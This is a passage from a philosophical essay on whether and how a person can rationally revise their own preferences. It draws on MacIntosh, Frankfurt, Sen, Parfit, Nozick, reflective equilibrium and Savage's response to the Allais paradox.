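Van Weelden (2018), in *On Two Interpretations of the Desire-Satisfaction Theory of Prudential Value*, borrows an example about Ronnie, who wants to dance at a party. Ronnie is attracted by the dancing, not by the combination of wanting to dance and dancing. On the object interpretation, his desire explains why dancing is good for him but isn't part of what is good. On the satisfaction interpretation, the desire is part of what is good, so one can produce more good by creating a desire that the facts already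 satisfy. If Ronnie is thinking about the dancing, a pill that makes him want to sit at home is no substitute for it.

The object interpretation does not rule out the pill by itself. Van Weelden points out that the two interpretations may agree completely about how well off anyone is. After taking the pill, Ronnie really would want to sit at home, so sitting at home would be the object of his desire. To reject the pill, we must also assume that the preferences he has *before* taking it determine the value of what happens afterwards.

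Rabinowicz makes a similar argument with the example of people who want the rain forests to survive even if nobody cared about them (quoted in McNaughton and Garrard's 1996 review of the debate). On his view, the forests' survival would still be valuable in that case, because people's actual preferences determine what is valuable. Similarly, the man who wants to live by the sea can judge the life he would have after the pill by what he wants today.

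Any theory of this kind has to say whose preferences, held at what time, determine which outcome is better. Parfit describes a choice between going to a party and staying at home to read *King Lear*. Whichever he chooses, he will never regret it. If the preferences he ends up with decide which evening was better, each evening would have been better than the other, which is impossible. Parfit therefore proposes comparing how strong his preferences would be in each case. Reading is then better if he would be very glad to have read and only mildly glad to have gone out. That seems right for an evening, but in the case of the contentment pill the comparison favours whichever life has the stronger satisfied preferences, and the pill can make its taker's satisfied preferences as strong as one likes.

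McNaughton and Garrard argue that the object interpretation isn't a form of utilitarianism, because it implies that a world where no one's preferences are satisfied can still have value. This is a serious objection to a theory of how well people's lives go, but a much weaker one to a theory of rational action. A person can rationally want the forests to survive for reasons unrelated to anyone's welfare, just as a parent can rationally die for a child.

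Rabinowicz and Österberg connect the two interpretations to two points of view. A benevolent spectator wishes other people well without wanting what they want, and so cares whether their preferences are satisfied. A participant takes on other people's preferences, and so cares about the things they want. McNaughton and Garrard doubt that detachment leads to the satisfaction interpretation, because they find it hard to see why a spectator who doesn't care about the things people want would care whether they get them. Whoever is right about spectators, people deciding what to do are participants in their own lives, so when the man considers moving, he thinks about the sea rather than about satisfying his preference.

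### Does version 2 rule out every change?

Version 2, which goes by present preferences, therefore has no difficulty with the drug or the pill. But it seems to rule out too many changes. Suppose a woman cares more about playing the cello than about anything else, and could painlessly become someone who cares most about chess. She would then stop practising, which is a loss by her present preferences, so under Version 2 she should refuse, however much she would enjoy the chess. For the same reason, she should refuse a change that her friends would call growth.

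Duncan MacIntosh accepts much of this. In *Prudence and the Reasons of Rational Persons* (2001), he argues that if holding a value affects only one's own actions, one should keep it, because people who hold a value are more likely to promote it. If keeping or dropping it would not affect the chance of getting its object, one may do either. Under version 2, the teenager may therefore give up on pop music, and she should if the ambition gets in the way of other things she wants. But version 2 seems to forbid giving up an attainable fundamental preference because one has come to doubt that it is worth having, which is the kind of revision most important to the rival view.

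In *Persons and the Satisfaction of Preferences*, MacIntosh (1993) makes the more surprising claim that present preferences can require a person to replace them. In MacIntosh's example, you have no marbles and want as many of mine as you can get. I am tired of guarding them, so I offer you five if you come to want exactly five. If you keep your present preference, you get none. Five is better than none by the standard of that preference, so you should change it.

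In a second version of the offer, you get the five marbles only if you come to hate marbles. MacIntosh thinks you should still change, even though you will wish you had none when they arrive. This reverses the contentment pill, because you get what you wanted but no satisfaction from it. Version 3 could easily imply that you should refuse, because the new hatred might be stronger than the old desire. MacIntosh defends accepting the offer by comparing it to buying life insurance. A parent who buys it wants the family to be secure after the parent's death, when the parent will no longer want anything. If it were rational to pursue only what one will still want when it comes about, buying insurance for that reason would make no sense.

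### Deterrence and the Prisoner's Dilemma

MacIntosh (1992), in *Preference-Revision and the Paradoxes of Instrumental Rationality*, applies the idea to nuclear deterrence. The leader of a nuclear power wants to minimise harm to everyone. An enemy will attack unless the leader would really retaliate, but retaliating after an attack would only add to the harm. The enemy knows that a leader who wants to minimise harm wouldn't retaliate. MacIntosh's solution is for the leader to acquire a fundamental preference for retaliating if attacked.

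On MacIntosh's figures, an attack would cause 50 units of harm and retaliation another 50. The enemy is certain to attack a leader who would never retaliate, so the expected harm is 50. If the leader comes to prefer retaliation, the chance of an attack falls to 1%, and the expected harm is 0.01 × 100 = 1. (MacIntosh scores the options by harm prevented, which gives different totals but the same ranking.) The leader's hatred of harm is therefore a reason to come to prefer retaliation, even though retaliating would itself cause harm.

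MacIntosh says that if the enemy attacks anyway, the leader would keep the new preference, even though it failed to deter the attack. The leader adopted it as a means, but now prefers retaliation for its own sake and no longer ranks minimising harm above it. The leader should, however, adopt a carefully limited preference, to retaliate only against attackers whom the threat could have deterred.

The Prisoner's Dilemma has a similar structure. For each of two prisoners, the best outcome is to confess alone, followed by both staying silent, both confessing, and staying silent alone. Whatever the other does, each does better by confessing, so both confess and get their third choice. David Gauthier proposed that each should adopt a disposition to cooperate with people who have the same disposition. In *Preference's Progress*, MacIntosh (1991) objects that once the other prisoner has chosen, the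 disposition can do no more good, so the reasoning that supported adopting it now supports dropping it. If the prisoners instead come to *want* to cooperate with suitable partners, neither has any reason to back out. This works only if they can detect each other's preferences, since otherwise pretending to want to cooperate would be enough.

A natural objection is that it can be rational to acquire a motive but not to act on it. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit imagines a robber who threatens to shoot a man's children one by one unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, then tells the robber to go ahead, because he loves his children. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber has to flee. It was rational to take the drug, and it would be irrational to undo its effects while the robber is in the house, but what the man does under its influence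 is still irrational. Parfit calls this "rational irrationality". On this view, the leader who retaliates may be acting irrationally as a result of a sensible precaution.

MacIntosh can reply that the drugged man seems to love his children while inviting their murder, whereas the leader has a coherent new ranking and acts on it. This is a fair defense of version 2, which judges each action by the preferences the person has when acting. But it will not satisfy anyone who thinks a pointless act of revenge is irrational even when the agent wants it wholeheartedly.

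Another puzzle is what justifies the new preference once the old one has gone. MacIntosh (2001) answers that the new preference can justify itself, since keeping it is the best way to satisfy it. But someone who took Arneson's pill could say the same about wanting to watch television. To exclude such cases, MacIntosh adds that a permissible preference must have developed from the person's earlier preferences through changes that did not work against them. Whether a present preference is permissible then depends on preferences the person no longer has, which is odd in a theory where otherwise only present preferences give reasons.

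MacIntosh's argument also covers few of the changes in preference that people actually go through, because it usually requires another person who responds to one's preferences. David Schmidtz suggested that people can have reason to adopt new ends even without such a person. Someone who wants only to survive may become bored and careless, and may survive longer by coming to want to raise children. MacIntosh replies that this just compensates for a failure of rationality, since someone who wanted survival above all would already have enough motive to be careful. Schmidtz's suggestion may be more useful for actual people, who do get bored.

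In both kinds of case, the person's reason for changing the preference comes from an end they already had. The leader who comes to want retaliation has found nothing good about retaliation. Gregory Kavka, who invented the toxin puzzle, objected by asking why satisfying a preference should matter to us if the preference isn't based on the features of the thing preferred. MacIntosh replies that people can care about something for its own sake without having any reason to, and that nature may have given them their first preferences. This explains how the leader could care about retaliation, but someone who doubts that a goal is worth having can't use this explanation to find out whether the goal is.

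## Can a consistent preference still be irrational?

Version 2 of the common view holds that people should do what best serves their present all-things-considered preferences. Its only standard for judging whether a goal is worth having is consistency. That standard lets us criticise the job candidate who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, but not Hume's character who prefers the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger, as long as his other preferences are consistent with that one.

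The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes between asking whether a person's attitudes fit together and asking whether the person has reason to hold them. The word "irrational" can be a complaint about either. Suppose a smoker wants health above everything else but intends, out of habit, to have a cigarette. Smoking would fit his intention, which conflicts with what he most wants. If he wanted the cigarette most, his attitudes would fit together, and a critic could only say that he has reason to care more about his health.

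To refute version 2, a critic has to find a consistent preference so defective that it is irrational to act on it. The philosopher Donald Hubin observes that the interest in irrational desires comes mainly from the question of whether satisfying one can make an action rational. A taste for bad television may be a defect, but someone with that taste still seems to act sensibly in turning on the set.

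### Preferences about preferences

One possible standard for judging a preference is the person's own view of what they want. In 1971, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that being a person requires caring which of one's desires lead to action. In *Frankfurt’s Compatibilism*, Sider defines a first-order desire as a desire to do something, and a second-order desire as a desire to have a first-order desire. A second-order volition is a wish for a particular desire to be the one that produces action. *Frankfurt's Theory* illustrates the difference with a psychologist who treats drug addicts. She may want to feel a craving for drugs, to understand her patients, without wanting the craving to make her take any.

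Frankfurt compared two addicts who both crave a drug and both have some desire to abstain. The unwilling addict wants not to act on the craving. The other, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, doesn't care which desire he acts on. A wanton may be good at reasoning about how to get what he wants. He could even have complete and transitive preferences and always maximise expected utility, so he could follow version 2 perfectly without ever asking whether his desires are worth having. Frankfurt denied that a wanton is a person in the full sense, but that doesn't show that a wanton acts irrationally.

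In *Rational Fools* (1977), the economist Amartya Sen made a similar proposal while attacking the assumption that self-interest alone moves people. He noted that this assumption is true by definition in revealed preference theory, where a consistent egoist, a consistent altruist and a consistent class warrior all count as maximising their own utility. He also noted that it is hard to tell from choices alone whether a person is inconsistent or their tastes have changed.

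Sen distinguished two ways of caring about other people. If hearing about torture makes you sick, your concern is *sympathy*, and helping to stop it also makes you feel better. If hearing about it doesn't make you feel worse off, but you think torture is wrong and are ready to act against it, your concern is *commitment*. People who act on a commitment may knowingly choose what is worse for them. According to *Amartya Sen’s commitments* (2012), they choose an outcome that they do not subjectively prefer whenever they tell an awkward truth or join a collective protest that requires personal sacrifice.

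Whether these people act against their preferences depends on what "preference" means. Bonnie stays home to babysit because she promised. She would be acting on a commitment in Sen's sense, but on Hausman's definition she also prefers to stay home. On that definition, people act against their preferences only through weakness of will or some similar failure. Sen's examples therefore refute the claim that rational people pursue only their own welfare, but that claim isn't part of version 2.

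Sen's other proposal is harder to absorb. He wrote that a person who uses a single ranking to express personal interest, welfare, moral judgment and actual choice "must be a bit of a fool", and he suggested that people also rank their rankings. Suppose a diner likes lamb best, then fish, then lentils, but wishes that she liked lentils best and lamb least. She ranks that ideal ordering at the top and her actual one near the bottom. Between them she places an ordering with fish first and lamb second, because coming to like fish best would bring her closer to her ideal. A ranking of the three dishes can't express her judgment that one ordering is better than another.

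The diner can criticise her own consistent preference for lamb on the basis of her meta-ranking. But Gary Watson objected to Frankfurt in 1975 that a second-order desire is just another desire. It is therefore unclear why the wish to like lentils should have authority over the liking for lamb, and not the other way round. If it has authority merely because it is about a first-order desire, a third-order desire should be able to overrule it in turn. For example, the diner may be tired of her own high-mindedness and wish that she could stop wishing to like lentils.

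Frankfurt replied that a person can end the series of higher-order desires by identifying decisively with one desire. He later described this as being wholehearted, or having no wish to change one's stance. This explains why the unwilling addict can call the craving alien without first working through fourth-order and fifth-order desires. But a fanatic can be just as wholehearted, so wholeheartedness can't show that a desire is worth having.

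Sometimes the higher-order attitude is the one that should change. Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery but thinks a better boy would turn him in. If Huck has to make his sympathy for Jim consistent with his opinion of that sympathy, he should change the opinion.

A conflict between levels shows that a person's attitudes don't fit together, but as with the money pump, it doesn't show which attitude to give up. A follower of Hume can also count meta-preferences among the present preferences that people should serve under version 2. The diner then has one set of preferences, about both food and her own tastes, and does whatever best serves the whole set. Watson held that authority belongs to what a person judges to be valuable, not to any desire. His view needs an account of when such judgments are correct.

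### What a better-informed person would want

A popular account of this kind holds that people should want what they would want under better conditions. Richard Brandt gave an influential version in 1979. He held that a desire is irrational if it would disappear after the person had considered the relevant facts repeatedly, vividly and at the right moments, a procedure he called cognitive psychotherapy. Suppose a man can't stand dogs because one bit him when he was three. He may have no false beliefs about dogs and know that most are harmless, yet his dislike might fade if he dwelt on the facts often enough. By Brandt's test, then, a fundamental preference can be irrational, which Hume's two tests did not allow.

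Followers of Hume can build something similar into their theory. Fehige (2001), in *Instrumentalism*, proposes that something matters to a person if representing it fully and vividly would please them. A plumber concentrating on a dripping tap isn't thinking about his children, but they still matter to him because the thought of their being happy would please him.

Fehige's formula needs several refinements. A drug might make someone enthusiastic about anything, a bad mood might spoil an otherwise pleasing thought, and a person who has lived in a cosy flat for years may no longer feel anything at the thought of living there. Fehige suggests asking how the person would feel when calm, sober and awake, and comparing the thought of having the thing with the thought of not having it. On this approach, the man who hates dogs may not have avoiding them as an end. Whether ends can be irrational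 therefore depends partly on how strictly one defines an end.

Picturing facts vividly can also distort desires. Someone who pictures in detail what goes on in the guests' intestines may lose all desire to give a dinner party. The desire then fails Brandt's test, though there was nothing wrong with wanting to give the party.

Peter Railton tried to avoid such problems by treating the better-informed self as an adviser. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill in a foreign country and craves milk. He is dehydrated, and milk would make him worse. A version of Lonnie who knew all this would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids. Railton asks what the adviser would want for Lonnie, not for himself. An adviser who already knew everything would not need a guidebook, but could still want Lonnie to buy one.

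Michael Smith's *The Moral Problem* (1994) describes the adviser as fully rational, meaning that he has all the relevant true beliefs, no false ones, and a coherent and unified set of desires. Smith's example is a squash player who is furious after a bad loss. A fully rational version of him would walk over and shake his opponent's hand. But if the actual player went over, he would hit his opponent with the racquet, so the adviser would want him to leave the court.

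Both examples are persuasive, but neither is a hard test of version 2. Lonnie wants milk because he thinks it will make him feel better, and the squash player presumably doesn't want to assault anyone once he has calmed down. Followers of Hume can accept the advice in both cases, since it only corrects a choice of means or a passing impulse. The theory goes beyond Hume only when the adviser rejects something the person wants for its own sake, and there it faces three objections.

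David Sobel argued in 1994 that no single adviser could know what every possible life is like. Someone who has only ever lived in an Amish community experiences that life without knowing what other lives are like, and an adviser who remembers being a rock musician can't have that experience. If he lives the Amish life with his memory wiped and then gets all his memories back, he has to compare the lives from memory, and his memory of one may affect how he remembers the others. Connie Rosati added in 1995 that people take in information through their own personalities, so someone who had learned what so many lives are like would have a different personality. It is then unclear why this new person's reactions should settle what is good for the original one.

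A supporter can answer that for most choices the adviser needs only limited knowledge. Lonnie's adviser has to know about milk and dehydration, but not about Amish life. This answer works when it is clear which facts are relevant. But a fact is relevant if it would affect what the adviser wants, and when the question is how to live, it is hard to know in advance which facts would do that.

The adviser may also be alien to the person it advises. Sobel pointed out that a vastly more capable self might see the original's life as most people see life after severe brain damage, and conclude that it was not worth continuing. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines meeting a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. It wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light, for reasons it can't explain to him, and tells him that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible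 mistake. Carlsmith would want the same thing if he went through the process that produced it. He still has to decide whether that process would give him insight or just replace his values.

One reply is to require the adviser to care about the actual person, with that person's limits and attachments. An adviser who cared about Carlsmith as he is might well recommend the puppies. But this concern has to be added to the adviser's information, and someone else designing the adviser could add a different one.

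This leads to what I think is the most damaging problem, which is that different ways of idealising a person give different answers.

Carlsmith describes a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist's adviser would recommend selfishness after reading it and generosity otherwise. The altruist would call the novel brainwashing before reading it, but would say afterwards that it had opened his eyes.

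Smith hoped that all fully rational people would converge on the same desires, in which case the choice of procedure would matter less. Nobody has shown that they would. One could trust only the verdicts that every reasonable procedure supports. The man's dislike of dogs would then probably count as irrational, but many disputes about how to live would remain unresolved. One could also let the altruist choose the procedure he now trusts. His present attitudes would then determine which idealisation counts, which brings the theory back to meta-preferences and close to version 2.

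### Reasons that come from the thing preferred

Parfit thought that all these theories are wrong about where reasons come from. In *Rationality and Reasons*, he argues that a desire-based theory traces a person's reasons either to their present desires or to what would move them after informed deliberation. On his own value-based theory, reasons come from facts about what is worth achieving. If an ambulance would save a stranger's life, that fact is a reason both to want the ambulance to come and to call it, and the caller's desire to save the stranger isn't part of that reason.

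Parfit explains the popularity of desire-based theories by pointing out that the two kinds of theory usually agree in part, because both imply that people usually have some reason to fulfil their desires. Most of what people want is worth having to some degree. Even when it isn't, getting it may bring pleasure, and going without may be distressing or distracting, which Parfit thinks also gives people reasons. But people often want the less valuable thing more, so the theories often disagree about which reason is stronger, and therefore about what to do. They disagree most deeply about reasons for *having* a desire, which Parfit thinks desire-based theories cannot explain.

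Parfit also separates having a reason from being rational. If someone falsely believes that his hotel is on fire, it may be rational for him to jump into the canal, although he has no reason to. So to show that a preference is irrational, a critic has to show that it is a mistake given what the person believes. Parfit describes a man whose preference meets this condition. The man is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. He cares about all his other future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, but would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain next Wednesday. He has no odd beliefs about Tuesdays. He knows that the agony will be his own and will hurt just as much as on any other day, and when Tuesday comes he minds it as anyone would.

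Suppose he needs an operation that will cause 100 units of pain on Tuesday or 10 on Wednesday. On Monday, he counts the Tuesday pain as 0 and the Wednesday pain as 10, so he would pay to have the operation on Tuesday. On Tuesday morning, he counts them as 100 and 10, and would pay much more to postpone it. This is time inconsistency, and a follower of Hume can criticise him for failing to plan around it. But Parfit's complaint applies on Monday, before his preference reverses, and would apply even if nobody could postpone the operation.

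We could remove the reversal by supposing that the man doesn't mind the sensations on Tuesday either. But a sensation he doesn't mind at all is hardly agony, and it is then no longer obvious what he is getting wrong. Sharon Street, in a 2009 defence of Future Tuesday indifference, argues that the usual descriptions leave out a great deal about how such a man would think and feel. She thinks that once we imagine him in enough detail to make him fully coherent, he looks more like a visitor from another planet than a confused human. On her view, we may find him very strange, but we have no grounds for saying that he is making a mistake.

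This is a good reason to distrust quick reactions to the case. It is a weaker reason in another of Parfit's examples, a man who cares about the suffering of anyone within a mile of him but not about suffering further away. He worries about a stranger 1,700 yards away and is indifferent to one at 1,800. His attitude needn't reverse with time, and we can easily imagine the pain, because other people feel it.

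Followers of Hume can reply that many ordinary attachments are arbitrary too. A woman may love the village where she happened to be born, and would have loved another if her parents had moved. Parfit's supporters will say that she can point to something about the village, such as the neighbours or the river, while the man can point only to a distance. That difference seems real, and it suggests that people expect a preference to rest on some feature that makes sense of it. But it doesn't prove that someone whose preference rests on no such feature is irrational.

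Each view has a drawback. On a desire-based theory, a man who would stay indifferent to next Tuesday's agony however much he reflected has no reason on Monday to avoid it, unless avoiding it serves something else he cares about. Parfit holds that the idea of a reason can't be explained in other terms, because to say that a fact "counts in favour of" something is only to say that it is a reason for it. Someone who doubts that there are reasons independent of anyone's desires will learn little from this. Still, Parfit can condemn the preference for destroying the world without relying on what the person who has it would want in other circumstances.

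### Nozick's structural conditions

Robert Nozick looked for a standard stronger than transitivity that doesn't require independent facts about value. He regarded instrumental rationality as the one part of rationality that every theory accepts, and asked whether rationality involves anything more. In *The Nature of Rationality* (1993), he proposed 23 conditions on rational preferences. Pacuit's lecture series *Rationality* (2010) sets out several of them.

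Suppose that Owen, a forty-year-old teacher, would rather be a judge. His ranking of careers is complete and transitive, but his preference could still break any of these five conditions:

| Condition | How Owen could break it |
|---|---|
| A person who prefers x to y would switch for a small gain, has a reason to prefer x, or has a reason to want to have that preference. | Owen can say nothing in favour of being a judge or of having the ambition, but wouldn't give it up for a small pay rise. |
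| A person does not desire something while also desiring not to desire it. | Owen wishes that he could stop wanting to be a judge. |
| Desires are in equilibrium with the person's beliefs about what caused them. | Owen realises that he wants to be a judge only because an uncle used to sneer at teachers, and he can't endorse the ambition once he knows this. |
| A person has no desires that he or she knows to be impossible to fulfil. | Owen wants to be the youngest judge in his country's history, and knows that the record is 31. |
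| A person has no goal without a feasible route to it, however long. | Owen makes it his goal to be a judge, although he knows that his country will never admit him to legal training. |

The conditions seem too strict in places. Few people would call a widow irrational for wishing that her husband were alive. Nozick's distinction between desires and goals helps explain why. A goal organises a person's plans, so it is pointless to keep one that nothing can advance, but a desire like the widow's need not organise anything. The ban on impossible desires is more plausible as a ban on letting them guide action.

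The conditions also seem too weak. Hume's character could want to destroy the world, want to want it, know where the desire came from, and have a feasible plan. His wish to protect his finger meets the first condition if that condition accepts any further preference as a reason. If it requires a *good* reason, Nozick needs a test for good reasons and has to take one from someone like Parfit.

Nozick's conditions can still be useful even if they don't rule out every monstrous preference. Owen can learn that his ambition has no support, or that it depends on an uncle's snobbery, without deciding whether judges do more valuable work than teachers. As with meta-preferences, though, he may still have to decide what to change. If he wishes he didn't want to be a judge, he could drop either the ambition or the wish.

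### What a follower of Hume can concede

Followers of Hume can accept much of this criticism without giving up version 2. They can agree that a person should correct derived preferences when the facts change, and that a preference can be criticized when it frustrates other preferences that matter more to the person. They can treat most of Nozick's conditions as extending the consistency requirement to a person's wishes about their own desires and to their beliefs about where those desires came from.

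Those who base rationality on a person's present preferences can also appeal to ideal advisers, because many people already want to be guided by what they would want if they were calmer and knew more. Carlsmith comes close to this position. He suggests that people can choose how much authority to give the attitudes of their hypothetical selves, but that no such self has authority over them automatically.

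Followers of Hume can also condemn a consistent preference on grounds other than irrationality. Bernard Williams discussed a man who treats his wife badly and doesn't care, even after thinking it over. Williams was willing to call him selfish and brutal, but thought it wrong to insist that he had a reason to behave better if nothing in his motivations could lead him to it. In the same way, a follower of Hume can call the man who would destroy the world a monster, and do everything possible to stop him, without accusing him of bad reasoning.

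Followers of Hume can't concede that a person whose preferences were fully informed, coherent and wholehearted could still be mistaken about what to want. But very few people have preferences like that. Most have ends that are vague, conflict with one another, or depend on influences they would reject if they noticed them. Humeans can therefore agree that most people have reason to revise even some of their fundamental preferences, provided the reason comes from something else those people care about.

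## How does reflection revise a preference?

The tests so far, from the money pump to Nozick's conditions, don't determine which of two conflicting attitudes a person should give up. The best-known method for deciding is reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts particular judgments and general principles in light of each other. Nelson Goodman described the procedure in 1955 to explain how people justify rules of reasoning, and John Rawls named it in 1971 and applied it to justice. A person can also apply it to their own preferences.

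### From rules of inference to justice

Goodman asked what justifies a rule of inference. One answer is that a rule is good if it produces good inferences, and an inference is good if it follows a good rule. Goodman agreed that this is circular but thought the circle harmless, because we can use each to correct the other. We amend a rule if it leads to an inference we can't accept, and we reject an inference if it breaks a rule we are unwilling to amend.

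The rule that whatever has always happened will go on happening implies that a man who has woken up every morning of his life always will. Nobody accepts this conclusion, so the rule needs amending. A gambler, on the other hand, may expect red because the roulette wheel has landed on black five times in a row. If he accepts that one spin doesn't affect the next, he should keep that rule and give up his expectation.

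Rawls started from considered judgments, which people make calmly, confidently and with nothing to gain from them, such as the judgment that slavery is unjust. He then looked for principles that would explain these judgments. The principle of maximising total happiness explains many of them, but it would permit slavery if the masters gained enough from it, and most people would sooner give up the principle than the judgment. Sometimes people revise the judgment instead. Someone may think it fair for talented people to keep everything they can earn, and also believe that nobody should be richer because of luck at birth. They may change their mind about earnings when they notice that talent is partly luck at birth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* points out that people have considered judgments at every level, from single situations up to first principles,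 so a principle can have some credibility before anyone tests it on cases.

The method has a narrow and a wide form. In a narrow equilibrium, as *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* explains, a small set of principles systematises one person's considered judgments, much as a grammar describes what a native speaker finds correct. To reach a wide equilibrium, the person also has to consider rival moral conceptions and the philosophical arguments about them. Norman Daniels, who developed the wide form, also included background theories, such as theories of what people are like. The comparison with grammar fails here because linguists can't normally argue native speakers out of their sense of what is grammatical, but people do argue each other out of judgments about justice. Rawls thought that a person might even want to change judgments that a principle fits perfectly, once the principle has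 been stated explicitly.

### The method applied to preferences

Suppose Ines wants to work out how to spend her time. She begins by collecting preferences that she is confident about. She turned down a better-paid job because it was far from her sister, she would rather have a cheap holiday with friends than a luxurious one alone, and she has never regretted leaving work early for a birthday. She ignores things she wanted only when she was angry or exhausted. (Rawls's other filter, having no personal stake, has to go, because people nearly always have a stake in their own preferences.)

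She then looks for a principle that explains most of the list, and decides that she cares more about time with people she loves than about money or comfort. Next she looks for preferences that conflict with this principle, and finds that on most Saturdays she would rather do paid overtime than visit her father.

Ines can change the preference, amend the principle or abandon it. She might amend the principle by adding that money comes first while she is in debt. This is reasonable if it also explains other things she wants, such as keeping her old car for another year, but it looks like an excuse if it explains only the Saturdays. If she can't find a reasonable amendment, she has to ask whether she is more confident of the principle or of the preference.

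So far she has used only the narrow form. In the wide form, she also considers other principles, such as wanting to be very good at something difficult, and asks where her liking for overtime came from. She may realise that she volunteers for overtime to avoid the visits, which are painful. If so, she wasn't doing it for the money, and she has to think about her father rather than her debts. Throughout, she relies on what she knows and wants now, and doesn't have to guess what an ideally informed version of herself would want.

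### Savage and the Allais choices

The most famous example of someone revising a preference in this way involves a founder of decision theory. As Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020), in *Savage’s response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, recount, the statistician Leonard Savage was at a symposium in Paris in May 1952, presenting the axioms that became the standard theory of rational choice under uncertainty. During a lunch break, the economist Maurice Allais asked him to make two hypothetical choices. In Savage's later version, with prizes in dollars, they are:

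- **Offer 1:** $500,000 for certain, or a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing.
- **Offer 2:** an 11% chance of $500,000, or a 10% chance of $2.5 million (and otherwise nothing).

Savage took the certain $500,000 in Offer 1 and the 10% chance of $2.5 million in Offer 2. Many people choose the same way. They take the fortune in Offer 1 because it is certain and they don't want to risk ending up with nothing. In Offer 2 they will probably get nothing anyway, and a 10% chance seems almost as good as an 11% chance, so they choose the prize that is five times as large.

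However, no utility function fits both choices. Let the utility of nothing be 0, the utility of $2.5 million be 1, and the utility of $500,000 be u. Someone who maximises expected utility takes the certain sum in Offer 1 only if u > 0.10 + 0.89u, or 0.11u > 0.10, and takes the chance of the larger prize in Offer 2 only if 0.10 > 0.11u. These conditions contradict each other, so Savage's choices violated his own theory.

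To find out where the conflict lay, Savage imagined a lottery with 100 tickets:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer 1, safer option | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Offer 1, riskier option | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Offer 2, safer option | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Offer 2, riskier option | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

If the winning ticket is between 12 and 100, Savage gets $500,000 in Offer 1 and nothing in Offer 2, whatever he chooses. His choice matters only for tickets 1 to 11, and for those tickets both offers give him the same choice between $500,000 for certain and a 10 in 11 chance of $2.5 million. Savage asked himself which of these he would rather have and found that he preferred the $500,000. He concluded that he should take the safer option in both offers, and so reversed his preference in Offer 2.

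Savage relied on the sure-thing principle. Under this principle, a person who would prefer one option if they knew an event would happen, and would not prefer the other option if they knew it wouldn't, should prefer the first option even without knowing whether the event will happen. Savage's example was a businessman who would buy a property if he knew the Republican would win the coming election, and would also buy it if he knew the Democrat would win. The businessman should buy it without waiting for the result.

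To satisfy the principle, Savage had to change one of his two answers, but he could have changed either, since taking the riskier option both times would also have worked. He chose which to change based on his preference about tickets 1 to 11. Someone who would rather have the ten chances in eleven should instead change the answer they gave to Offer 1.

Savage wrote that he had "corrected an error", although he still felt drawn to his original choices. He compared himself to a man buying a car for $2,134.56 who is tempted to have a radio fitted for another $93.85, because that seems little next to the price of the car. The man then realises that he would never pay $93.85 for a radio if he already owned the car. Dietrich and colleagues think that both cases arise because people respond less to a difference when it comes on top of something large. The step from a 10% to an 11% chance therefore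 feels smaller than the step from no risk to a 1% risk. Dietrich and colleagues object that Savage doesn't explain why one comparison is correct and the other mistaken.

The objection is stronger against Savage's choice than against the car buyer's. The $93.85 would buy the same things whether or not the buyer has just spent $2,000, so he has a good reason to consider the radio on its own. Savage needs a similar reason for considering tickets 1 to 11 on their own, and a defender of the Allais choices denies that he has one.

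Dietrich and colleagues also break Savage's revision down into steps, using the philosopher John Broome's theory of reasoning. Savage first finds that he has a preference about tickets 1 to 11, without reasoning his way to it. He then reasons from that preference to a new one about Offer 2. This leaves him with two contradictory preferences, because in Broome's theory reasoning can add attitudes but can't remove them. The old preference has to fade by itself. Savage described something like this after noticing a cycle in his own preferences. When he looked at the three together, he found that at least one was "not a preference at all, at any rate not any more".

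Savage had understood the odds over lunch, so his change of preference did not correct a misreading of the offers. Dietrich and colleagues suggest that he kept his new preference, which might fade in someone else, because he approved of looking at the problem as a table of tickets, which was how his own theory represented choices.

### Rejecting the principle instead

A person who goes through the same steps can decide that the principle should give way. In Offer 1, someone who takes the riskier option and draws ticket 1 has given up a guaranteed fortune. In Offer 2, someone who does the same also gets nothing, but was probably going to get nothing whichever option they chose. The first outcome may be much harder to live with, even though the table lists both as $0.

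Savage's defenders can answer that the table then describes the outcomes badly. If "nothing, after giving up a certain fortune" is worse than plain "nothing", the two should have different utilities, and the choices no longer break the principle. This is a fair reply for people who expect to suffer from regret. But if defenders may redescribe outcomes whenever a choice breaks the principle, no choice can count against it.

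Another way to reject the principle is to say that the spread of possible results matters in itself. Lara Buchak, in *Risk and Rationality* (2013), defends a rule on which a person starts from the worst possible result and then adds each improvement, multiplied by a weight that depends on the chance of doing at least that well. A cautious person might use the square of that chance. If the three prizes have utilities of 0, 0.5 and 1, the options come out as follows:

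- Offer 1, safer option: 0.5
- Offer 1, riskier option: 0.99² × 0.5 + 0.10² × 0.5 = 0.495
- Offer 2, safer option: 0.11² × 0.5 = 0.006
- Offer 2, riskier option: 0.10² × 1 = 0.010

This person makes both of the Allais choices while following a definite rule, so nobody can dismiss the choices as mere confusion.

Someone who rejects the sure-thing principle needs some way of keeping to plans, like the people in earlier sections whose preferences reverse with time. Suppose the organisers reveal that the winning ticket is between 1 and 11 and let this person choose again. Taking the $500,000 would mean abandoning their choice in Offer 2, and taking the gamble would mean abandoning their choice in Offer 1. The cautious person above would gamble, because (10/11)² is 0.83, which is more than 0.5. They may still think it worth rejecting the principle. Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, argues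 that an expected-utility analysis is only an argument by analogy, which compares a real decision to a gambler's decision in a pure game of chance. The analogy may or may not be convincing in a given case, and sometimes other arguments are better.

### What people do when they see the conflict

The economist Itzhak Gilboa proposed that behavior is irrational for a person if they would want to change it after someone explained the analysis to them. On this view, experiments can show whether the Allais choices are mistakes.

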